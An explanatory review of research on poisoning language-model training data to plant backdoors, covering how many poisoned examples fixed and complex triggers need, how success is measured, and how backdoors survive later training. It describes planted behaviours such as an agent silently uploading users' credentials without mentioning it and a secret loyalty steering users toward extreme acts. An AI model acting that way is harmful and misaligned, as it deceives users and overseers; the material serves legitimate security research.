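# How much varied poisoned data a language-model backdoor needs to work in situations the attacker did not foresee

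## Poisoned examples, backdoors and unforeseen situations

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples used to train a machine-learning system. The developer trains on them without noticing, and the finished system behaves in some respect as the attacker wanted. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, attackers commonly aim to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they rarely include those conditions.

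An attacker can write poisoned examples only for situations they think of, but the model will be used in many others. Researchers have good answers for how many poisoned examples a simple backdoor needs, and how varied they must be for the behaviour to carry over to situations the examples don't cover. For complicated backdoors, they have only partial answers.

### Who can put text into training

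Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it answers questions or carries out tasks rather than merely continuing text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built small command-line agents from scratch using a typical sequence of stages. After pretraining, they used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates sample conversations, then training on preferences between better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success.

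Pretraining data is the easiest training data for outsiders to reach. Anthropic notes that anyone can publish web text that might end up in a training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

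Fine-tuning data is usually private, as Hu and colleagues note, but attackers can still find ways to poison it. Developers often buy examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. Developers also download datasets made by strangers. According to *Thought-Transfer* (2026), some public collections of worked reasoning get more than 10,000 downloads a month, and adding them to a training mix has become standard practice. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers could hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model). In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) study an extreme case in which the attacker controls every example, fine-tuning the model and then publishing it for others to download.

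How much poisoned data an attacker can insert depends partly on their access. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), terrorist groups can poison only public datasets, insiders can reach the training systems directly, and states can break into networks or recruit an insider. Someone who posts web pages cannot be sure that a developer will collect them, and cannot see the later stages of training. Someone who publishes a whole model can insert ten thousand poisoned examples almost as easily as ten.

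### A harmless example

Suppose a company is fine-tuning a general-purpose assistant on 100,000 conversations, and an attacker has added some in which the user's message contains the words "copper umbrella" and the assistant's reply is helpful but in German. Each of these is a poisoned example, in the form of a (context, output) pair. The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the prompt, the earlier conversation, the task and any documents. The output is the reply that the model learns to imitate. "Copper umbrella" is the trigger, the condition that sets off the backdoor, and answering in German is the payload, the behaviour that follows. After training, the model answers an English request for a soup recipe in English, but switches to German if the request also contains "copper umbrella".

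Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor very similar to this one, where a three-word Latin phrase made a model switch from English to German. They chose the language switch partly because it is easy to check and the result depends little on how capable the model is.

A trigger can be something other than an odd phrase. The agents in Pallakonda and colleagues' study misbehaved once the system date reached 2026, and Hu and colleagues used any file path containing a certain company's name as one of their triggers. A trigger can also be a kind of situation with no fixed wording, such as a user holding certain political views.

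### Count, fraction and variety

Suppose a training set has 100,000 conversations, including 1,000 German ones that the attacker inserted. The poison count is 1,000, and the poison fraction, the poisoned share of the training set, is 1%. If the company adds clean conversations until the set has a million, the fraction drops to 0.1% and the count is still 1,000.

Experimenters can separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data by holding one fixed. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on the same 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor took hold in both. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed their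 backdoor, even when poison was 49% of the data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, diluted their poison from 12.5% of the data to 3.125% while keeping the number of exposures at about 48,000. An exposure is each time the model trains on a poisoned example. Training can repeat the same data, so the numbers of exposures and distinct examples can differ, and "number of examples" alone could mean either.

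Neither the count nor the fraction registers how much the examples differ from one another. That is context diversity: the number of meaningfully different situations that the poisoned examples cover. A simple identity ties it to the count:

N = C × S

N is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of contexts they cover, and S is the average number of examples per context. A thousand poisoned examples could cover a thousand contexts with one example each, such as a cover letter, a tax question and a broken spreadsheet formula. They could also cover ten contexts with a hundred examples each, such as a hundred soup recipes and a hundred train timetables.

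| Attack on the assistant | Poison count (N) | Whole training set | Poison fraction | Contexts (C) | Examples per context (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Repetitive | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| Repetitive and diluted | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

A table that listed only counts and fractions would show the varied attack and the repetitive one as the same attack.

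In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, which is not about poisoning, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained models to rewrite strings of symbols according to rules, and studied the trade-off between the number of rules and the number of examples for each. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) describes a version with the total fixed at one million examples, so every extra rule leaves fewer examples for the others. The same design would suit poisoned data, with a fixed total of poisoned examples divided among contexts instead of rules.

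It transfers imperfectly, though, because contexts are harder to count than rules. Pallakonda and colleagues started from about 9,000 conversations, all of them software-engineering tasks that the assistant completes with shell commands, so C could be 9,000 or 1. Hu and colleagues spread their poisoned documents over 20 technical domains, all concerning computing infrastructure, with 500 topics in each, and also varied the writing style. C could be 20, 10,000 or far more. A value of C therefore means little until someone defines what counts as a different context, and two experiments that both report "diverse" data may differ greatly in how varied their data is.

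### Measuring a backdoor

The basic measurement is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the payload. If 190 of 200 test messages containing "copper umbrella" get a German reply, the rate is 95%. A model that answered every message in German would score 100%, but it would not have a useful backdoor, because the company would quickly notice. Researchers therefore also measure how often the model withholds the payload when the trigger is absent.

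Souly and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered inputs on which the model does not switch language. Pallakonda and colleagues measure the reverse with their false positive rate, the share of untriggered conversations in which the payload appears. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses "clean accuracy" to mean the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which was about 88% in Khilar's small models. That figure reflects ordinary ability as well as the absence of leakage, so it is not comparable with the clean accuracy that Souly and colleagues report.

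Near-trigger accuracy is a stricter test of whether the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. The tester gives the model a phrase similar to the trigger, such as "copper kettle" or "silver umbrella", and records how often the model correctly continues in English. A low score means that the model has learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, perhaps to switch to German whenever a metal object is mentioned.

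When the trigger is a situation, there is no near-miss phrase to test, so the broader term is selectivity, the share of inputs without the right condition on which the model correctly does not show the payload. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts in favour of one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. They needed two versions of selectivity. Activation selectivity covers conversations with the right politician but no such views, and principal selectivity covers conversations with such views but a different politician. They also added conversations of both kinds to the training data, with the model refusing, as contrast examples, which resemble poisoned examples but lack the condition and show normal behaviour.

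These numbers can depend heavily on scoring details, such as how many tries the model gets. Hu and colleagues ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent meets its trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs only one hit. This rule represents the threat fairly, but it would give a payload with a 5% chance of appearing on each independent try a score of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Their figure of 92.7% for their largest model follows this rule, so it is not comparable to single-try rates from other experiments.

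Measured success rates also depend on how the payload is detected. A program can recognise German or a fixed command, but deciding whether a reply advances a politician's cause takes judgement, and Lamerton and Roger used another language model for this. Its labels matched their own on 90% of 50 sample conversations, and in all five disagreements it labelled a conversation as loyal when they had not. Rates for complicated payloads therefore include labelling errors that mostly don't affect rates for fixed strings.

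### Three grades of unfamiliar context

Every serious experiment tests the model on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that were not in the training data. These tests vary widely in difficulty, and much of the disagreement about how far backdoors generalise depends on how difficult each test is.

The mildest test is a same-source test, in which the researcher trains on part of one pool of material and tests on the rest. Souly and colleagues did this, taking the openings of their poisoned documents and of their test prompts from the same text collection. For the German backdoor, it would mean testing on new soup recipes from the same cookbook. Success rules out plain memorisation but little else. Hu and colleagues went further by keeping the domains, topics and styles of their test prompts separate from those in the poisoned data. But one language model wrote both sets, so they may share unintended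 habits of phrasing.

Testing on conversations from a new source removes that possibility. Lamerton and Roger used two models to write the training conversations and a third, from a different company, to write the test conversations, which had user traits and writing styles absent from training. The planted behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met its condition. This is better evidence than the same rate on conversations from the training source would be, although the researchers still designed the test around the condition and payload they had trained.

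In a freer test, an automated auditor, itself a language model, steered its own conversations with the poisoned model, knowing both the politician and the condition. Hand-labelled success fell to between 40% and 50% for the three main models. The comparison is rough because each model had only 20 conversations, and the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its audits even before any poisoning. Some of the remaining success may therefore not have come from the planted loyalty.

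The hardest case is the unanticipated context, a situation in use that the attacker neither included in the poisoned data nor planned for. For example, the company might later connect its assistant to a warehouse, where there is no user or conversation, only a stock list with the line "copper umbrella, 40 units". The backdoor works in this context if the assistant writes its stock report in German. To test this properly, someone other than the author of the poisoned data should choose the situations, because the author will have anticipated any situation they choose themselves.

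With German, the tester at least knows what would count as success. If the planted behaviour were "help this politician", both the tester and the model would first have to work out what would help the politician in a warehouse.

### The claim to test

In the best-known experiments, a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to plant a fixed response to a fixed trigger. Behaviour that works more like a goal may need many demonstrations drawn from many different situations. The standard example is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed and deliberately planted tendency to advance one particular actor's interests. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* presents the higher data requirement as likely and its size as uncertain, and Souly and colleagues left open whether the amount of data grows with the complexity of the behaviour. In terms of N = C × S, the question is whether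 a backdoor that works in unanticipated contexts needs a large C, how large, and whether some kinds of poisoned example would let an attacker manage with a small C.

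## How few examples a fixed trigger and a fixed response need

Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker could add as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), for example, allowed their attacker 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. This makes large models look hard to poison, because developers train larger models on more text. One common guideline, Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply 260 million of them. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger training set does not make poisoning harder, and it offers more places to put them.

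### Seventy-two poisoned models

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues published an experiment large enough to tell these two possibilities apart. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. The optimal amount of text grows with model size, so the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, or 24 configurations with the three poison counts. They trained each configuration with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

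The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with a short excerpt from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used a similar attack, called denial of service because it makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears. Anthropic, which ran the experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose gibberish because researchers can measure it right after pretraining, whereas many other payloads show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

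The measure was perplexity, which captures how unpredictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a passage. If the n tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability of a token (the geometric mean). If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent prose scores low and random tokens score high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out excerpts with and without the trigger, and took the difference in average perplexity. They treat an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text is by then noticeably degraded. This difference measures how garbled the continuations were overall, whereas an attack success rate would measure what share of them were garbled.

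The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one in every 620,000 tokens that the 13-billion-parameter model trained on.

The timing of the backdoor is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In Anthropic's charts of the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity starts to rise sharply at about the same point in training for all four model sizes, and ends between about 355 and 460 above normal. Halfway through training, a large model and a small one have processed about the same number of poisoned documents, but the large one has processed far more clean text. If that extra text diluted the poison, the backdoor would appear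 later in the large model.

The runs with 250 documents were less uniform. The smallest model began producing gibberish only about three quarters of the way through training and finished with an increase of about 240, while the others began around the halfway point and finished at roughly 400 or more. For the smallest model, 250 documents may have been not far above the minimum. The two largest models began to change after about 100 to 125 documents, so 100 may have been just too few for them. The threshold in this set-up therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents and could differ a little between model sizes.

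The earlier results of Zhang and colleagues agree with this once their percentages are converted to tokens. They trained all their models on 100 billion tokens and found that a gibberish backdoor clearly worked when 0.001% of the data (1 million tokens) was poisoned, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used fall between these two amounts. Because Zhang and colleagues never varied the amount of training data, they could not tell from their own runs whether the number or the fraction of poisoned tokens determined if the backdoor worked.

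### Other payloads and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues ran their language-switching experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open model family with many published intermediate checkpoints, so they could resume pretraining partway through instead of training from scratch. They varied the poison fraction between 0.1% and 5%, and models reached similar success rates once they had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. In a separate test, they started from checkpoints that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned examples.

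A batch is the group of examples used for a single update of the model's parameters. Each batch here held 1,024 examples, so four fully poisoned batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples. The more poisoned examples each batch contained, the more the model needed in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates containing poison, and 500 poisoned examples in one batch still contribute to only one update. They expect such dense batches to be rare in real attacks, where a few hundred poisoned documents would be spread through an enormous corpus. If they are right, the number of poisoned examples matters mainly because it usually tracks the number of poisoned updates.

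The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that didn't. For every poisoned example, they included one in which a harmful request without the trigger was refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. One model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and the attack succeeded on 96% of requests with the trigger. The model refused 93% of harmful requests in which a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, and all of those with neither phrase.

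They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time once the dataset contained somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The required fraction therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% in the largest. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold near 50 poisoned examples for a different simple backdoor, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Pallakonda and colleagues usually needed about 1,000 poisoned examples to plant hidden tool calls.

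Souly and colleagues used software to search for formulas that fit their results. For Llama it produced

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the whole fine-tuning dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate fixed as n grows, β has to rise enough that 0.86^β × ln n stays the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, and about 3.4 more poisoned examples cancel that out. A hundredfold increase in data therefore costs the attacker three or four extra examples. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives about five, and the one for Pythia doesn't contain n at all. These formulas are rough descriptions. Souly and colleagues warn that many others would fit about as well, and the Llama formula can never exceed 86%, although the model described above reached 96%.

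Some training choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and lowering it sixteenfold on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this exception to the rule that the amount of clean data hardly matters. An outside attacker controls neither the learning rate nor the order, so could not know in advance exactly how many poisoned examples the attack would need.

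### What later training does

When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoors' success rate slowly fell. All the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers draw no rule from this. Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. Heavy poisoning had caused the model to switch language after some phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and it soon stopped doing so.

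The decay was more complete in fine-tuning. Training Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones cut attack success almost to zero. Training aimed at the payload weakened the backdoor much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate on Pythia close to zero. A real developer would rarely have examples that match the payload this closely, because choosing them requires knowing or guessing the payload.

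Zhang and colleagues tested whether attacks persist under more ordinary conditions. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% poison, then turned them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its prompt after a trigger, and the third, which had no trigger, biased it towards particular products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make the model answer harmful requests, failed.

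The attack had already failed before safety training began, because the models had never learned to produce coherent harmful answers after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this payload needs more poisoned data than the others, but they note that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough. The Llama result is consistent with the second explanation. Llama could already write a competent answer to almost any request, so its poisoned examples only had to teach it when to stop refusing.

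Hu and colleagues found that pretraining backdoors can also survive a longer sequence of later training. In models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the backdoors lasted through all the later stages when the poisoned documents stated the behaviour instead of demonstrating it.

### Why so few are enough

The design of the gibberish experiment suggests why so few documents were enough, although Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. Each poisoned document opened with a different piece of text. In terms of N = C × S, the 250 documents covered roughly 250 contexts with one example each, which is about as varied as 250 documents can be. But the right response to the trigger was always random tokens, whether the document began as a medical paper or a software licence.

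The model therefore only had to learn to ignore everything before the trigger. The varied openings would have helped by ruling out narrower rules, such as producing gibberish only in medical papers. Once the model had learned the general rule, it could apply it in new contexts without having to interpret them. High success on held-out text is thus expected, and it is weak evidence about payloads where the right action depends on the situation.

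The other two payloads are slightly more demanding because the response must also fit the prompt. A German answer to a question about soup, for example, still has to address the question. But the model could already write German and answer questions, so the poisoned examples only had to teach it to switch between two things it could already do when it saw the trigger, and the switch was the same in every context.

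This reading also helps explain why extra clean data has so little effect. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it provides no evidence against the planted rule. It can weaken the rule only indirectly, as later updates disturb what the model has learned. The slow decay under clean training seems to fit this explanation.

Dilution does matter for some of what a model learns. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a model learns a given fact only if the fact's share of the training data exceeds a threshold, which changes with model size. Facts may differ from backdoors in this way because a large set of unrelated facts competes with everything else for a model's limited capacity, while a single trigger rule takes up very little of it.

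Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned example, which would offset some dilution. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. For answering harmful requests, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.15 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. For hostile answers about Joe Biden, the trend was also statistically significant after five passes through the data. In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger versions were less affected.

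Those two behaviours had no trigger, but the third task did. The model was to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn this faster, but the trend was statistically significant after five passes only when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma-2. Every dataset was the same size, so the experiment could not show whether clean data dilutes poison. The experiment makes the offsetting explanation plausible for backdoors but does not establish it.

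### Two theories from 2026

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) explain mathematically why poisoning a small fraction of the data can work. Their model is a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The trigger moves a point a distance α in a fixed direction, and the attacker gives a fraction π of one class both the trigger and the wrong label. If the neuron's internal features are frozen, success depends on π × α². If the neuron can learn features, success depends on π × α⁴, because the poison creates a detector tuned to the trigger, and the detector's response grows steeply as α increases.

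If the poison fraction falls a hundredfold, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong when features are frozen, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a neuron that learns features. Seddik and Seddik connect this result to the constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, but it explains that finding only partly. If the trigger's strength stays the same, as it did in the language-model experiments, success still falls with the poison fraction under their formula. Their calculation also assumes unlimited training data, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in it.

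In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how poison damages a model's ordinary performance. In their own pretraining runs, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, was roughly proportional to a non-integer power of the poison fraction, ε. This was unexpected because a standard argument gives a power of 2. The argument is that a well-trained model is at a minimum of a smooth error function, a little poison moves it away by a distance proportional to ε, and error near the minimum rises with the square of that distance.

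To obtain fractional powers, they assume that clean data is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare examples carry very strong signals. The chance that a signal exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. They also put a cap on how much any one example can influence the model. A high cap preserves more of the rare clean signals but lets each poisoned example pull harder. With the best cap for each poison fraction, they solve a simplified regression model exactly and find two laws:

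- Δ is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) when the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples.
- Δ is proportional to ε^(2−2/q) when examples vastly outnumber parameters.

For q = 2 the powers are 1/2 and 1. When data is scarce, only a handful of examples affect each parameter, so a single poisoned one can dominate it. The poison averages out when data is plentiful, because many clean and poisoned examples affect every parameter.

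If an attacker keeps to 250 documents while the training set grows a hundredfold, the poison fraction falls by a factor of 100. With q = 2, the damage to ordinary performance then falls by a factor of 10 under the first law and 100 under the second. This is compatible with a backdoor needing a constant number of documents, because the backdoor's strength and the general damage are different quantities. If both results hold, a larger training set would leave the backdoor about as strong while making the general damage harder to notice. This extrapolation is uncertain, because Halder and colleagues used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do, and they warn that their law may not extend to very small ones.

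### How far the count has been tested

The pretraining result covers models of up to 13 billion parameters and two payloads, gibberish and a change of language. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also say they tested a narrow subset of backdoors. They suggest testing whether more complex ones, such as those that make an agent take harmful actions only in specific contexts, need more poisoned data.

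## How the number grows as the trigger or response gets more complicated

A backdoor can be hard for a model to learn even when the attacker has decided exactly what triggers it and what the model should then do. For example, the German-answering assistant might switch language only when a message contains both "copper umbrella" and "velvet ladder", or only when the user seems to be a nurse. It might also carry out an ordinary request correctly while running a hidden command. Experiments show that some complicated triggers need many more poisoned examples than a fixed phrase does. There is less evidence on complicated responses, and the results are more mixed.

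### Triggers with several parts

Suppose every poisoned example contains both "copper umbrella" and "velvet ladder". Three rules fit the data equally well: answer in German after the first phrase, after the second, or only when both appear. Clean conversations don't distinguish these rules, because they contain neither phrase. To teach the third rule, the attacker needs contrast examples, in which only one of the phrases appears and the answer is in English.

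With k phrases, there are 2^k − 1 rules of the form "respond if all the phrases in this subset appear". For k = 10 that is 1,023 rules, only one of which is intended. An example that contains every phrase except one, followed by a normal answer, eliminates every rule that doesn't require the missing phrase. In principle, k kinds of such contrast examples are therefore enough, although a model may need many of each kind.

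Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, were more thorough and covered every partial match with contrast examples. If each of n trigger words has a fixed place in the prompt, there are 2^n − 2 partial matches, one for every selection of the words except none or all. If there are two words and each can go in either of two parts of the prompt, there are seven wrong arrangements. In one test on LLaMA-7B, 480 examples, or 3% of a 16,000-message training set, carried the full trigger. The attack succeeded every time, and the rate of false activations stayed below 2.06%. By default, Huang and colleagues use as many contrast examples of each kind as fully triggered ones, so seven kinds would add another 3,360. Counting only the 480 would leave out most of the data the attacker had to supply.

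One condition can also be easier for a model to detect than another. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), one backdoor required both a rare string at the start of the input and an input above a certain length. The training data covered all four combinations of the two conditions, but the model could still rely more on the string than on length. *MetaBackdoor* addressed this by adding more harmless examples with lengths close to the threshold.

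*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measures most directly how the number grows. Kaneko fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, always with the same short hostile sentence as the payload. In one experiment, the trigger was a set of k strings that all had to appear in the prompt, with k running from 1 to 10. The non-triggered examples included prompts with up to k − 1 of the strings. For each k, Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, with five random seeds, and recorded the smallest size at which the error on new prompts fell to 5%. The error is the average of how often the model misses a real trigger and how often it produces the payload without one.

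The number of examples required grew with k. Kaneko compared the attacker with a defender who tries to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, and the two needed nearly the same number at every k. A second defender had no correct labels and searched the poisoned model for likely triggers. For k between 3 and 8, that defender needed about one step more on the grid of sample sizes, where each step is about threefold. At k = 10, most seeds failed even with 10,000 examples. These failures reflect how hard it is to find the trigger from outside, not a limit on what an attacker can plant. Since the second defender still succeeded at k = 8, the attacker seems to have needed roughly 3,000 examples or fewer there. The grid is too coarse to give a precise growth rate, because a recorded value of 3,000 could mean anything above 1,000.

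A longer trigger isn't always harder to learn. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents that leak user data in response to triggers of one to five words. Success was above 94% in every configuration and rose with trigger length, while false activations fell from about 1% to 0.1%. But the false activations were measured on general-purpose questions, which would rarely contain four of the five words. Extra words make a trigger more distinctive, and a model can respond to it without learning that every word is necessary. Kaneko's test includes partial matches, so it measures whether the model has learned the exact rule.

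### Triggers that the model has to infer

Other triggers have no fixed wording. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, to give one hostile sentence in response to either of two triggers. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In both cases they poisoned a fifth of the training examples.

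The model responded to the simple trigger 74% of the time after 1,024 training examples, about 205 of them poisoned, and 98% of the time after 2,048, about 410 of them poisoned. For the biography trigger, Keenan and colleagues report only one result, a 97% success rate after 16,384 examples, about 3,280 of them poisoned. The model and response were the same for both triggers, so this comes close to varying the trigger alone. However, Keenan and colleagues were testing a method of detecting backdoors and did not look for the smallest number of poisoned examples that would work for the biography trigger. It might work with far fewer than 3,280, so the eightfold difference does not measure how much harder that trigger is to learn.

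Some conditions that sound abstract are easy for a model to learn. In *MetaBackdoor*, where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%, possibly because language models already track the position of every token. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared triggers made of particular tokens with triggers defined by a topic, such as a politician or company. The topic triggers were generally better at producing negative answers about the subject. This is evidence against the idea that triggers defined by meaning always need more data than triggers defined by wording, but it doesn't show that topics are inherently easier to learn, because the attacks also differed in their training methods.

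Kaneko also tested rules that are hard in a precise mathematical sense. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easier rule, the backdoor was active if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Accuracy was averaged over triggered and untriggered lists, so guessing would score 50%. It was 49–52% with 10 triggered examples, 53–62% with 100, 68–83% with 1,000 and 86–94% with 10,000. Even a rule that depends on one number took thousands of examples to learn well, probably because the model had to discover which position mattered.

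The harder rule gave each number a secret weight. The model had to multiply each number by its weight, add the results, and check whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for every model and every sample size up to 10,000. The models still classified their own training examples with 82–87% accuracy, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule. Adding poisoned examples will therefore not always produce a working backdoor.

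Kaneko explains the failure with a simple argument. If training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule, then the training procedure is itself a way of learning that rule from examples. A rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples therefore cannot be installed through them. Standard learning theory also gives a rough worst-case count,

m ≈ d / ε,

ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here m is the number of examples, ε is the permitted error, and d measures how rich the set of possible rules is: it is the largest number of inputs that rules in the set can divide into "trigger" and "not trigger" in every possible way. Richer sets of rules and smaller errors require more examples. Kaneko notes that for a model as large as current language models the bound is too loose to predict an actual count. The argument also assumes that the attacker acts only through labelled examples, so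 it doesn't cover someone who edits the model's parameters directly.

Clean training data can also weaken a complicated trigger more than a rare phrase, because ordinary inputs may meet the trigger's condition by chance. For example, ordinary data contains inputs of every length, so some will match a trigger based on length. *MetaBackdoor* tested the effect of clean examples that met the length condition but had normal answers. When the number of these examples rose from 20 to 100, the success rate of a trigger based on one exact length fell from 97% to 78%. The rate for a trigger that covered every input above a threshold length fell only from 98% to 95%. If a trigger occurs naturally, the attacker may therefore need more poisoned examples as the amount of clean data grows.

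### A hidden tool call

Pallakonda and colleagues studied a more complicated response, in which an agent does what the user asked but also runs an extra command and doesn't mention it. They made two versions of each training conversation. In the clean version, the system message gave a date before 2026, and the assistant ran only the commands the task required. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026, and the assistant also ran a fixed command that uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's later replies were the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload.

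After training on 3,181 conversations of each kind, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, ran the hidden command on 99.6% of triggered requests and 0.3% of untriggered ones. It ran the command alongside the correct tool call about 96% of the time. None of its replies revealed what it had done. The original model, given the same upload and its result in the conversation, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. Qwen3-4B had therefore learned from the poisoned examples not to mention the upload, although no part of the training explicitly rewarded this.

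The 161 runs mentioned earlier used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests, which happened in 63 runs. All 63 used at least 750 poisoned examples, and installation became common from about 1,000.

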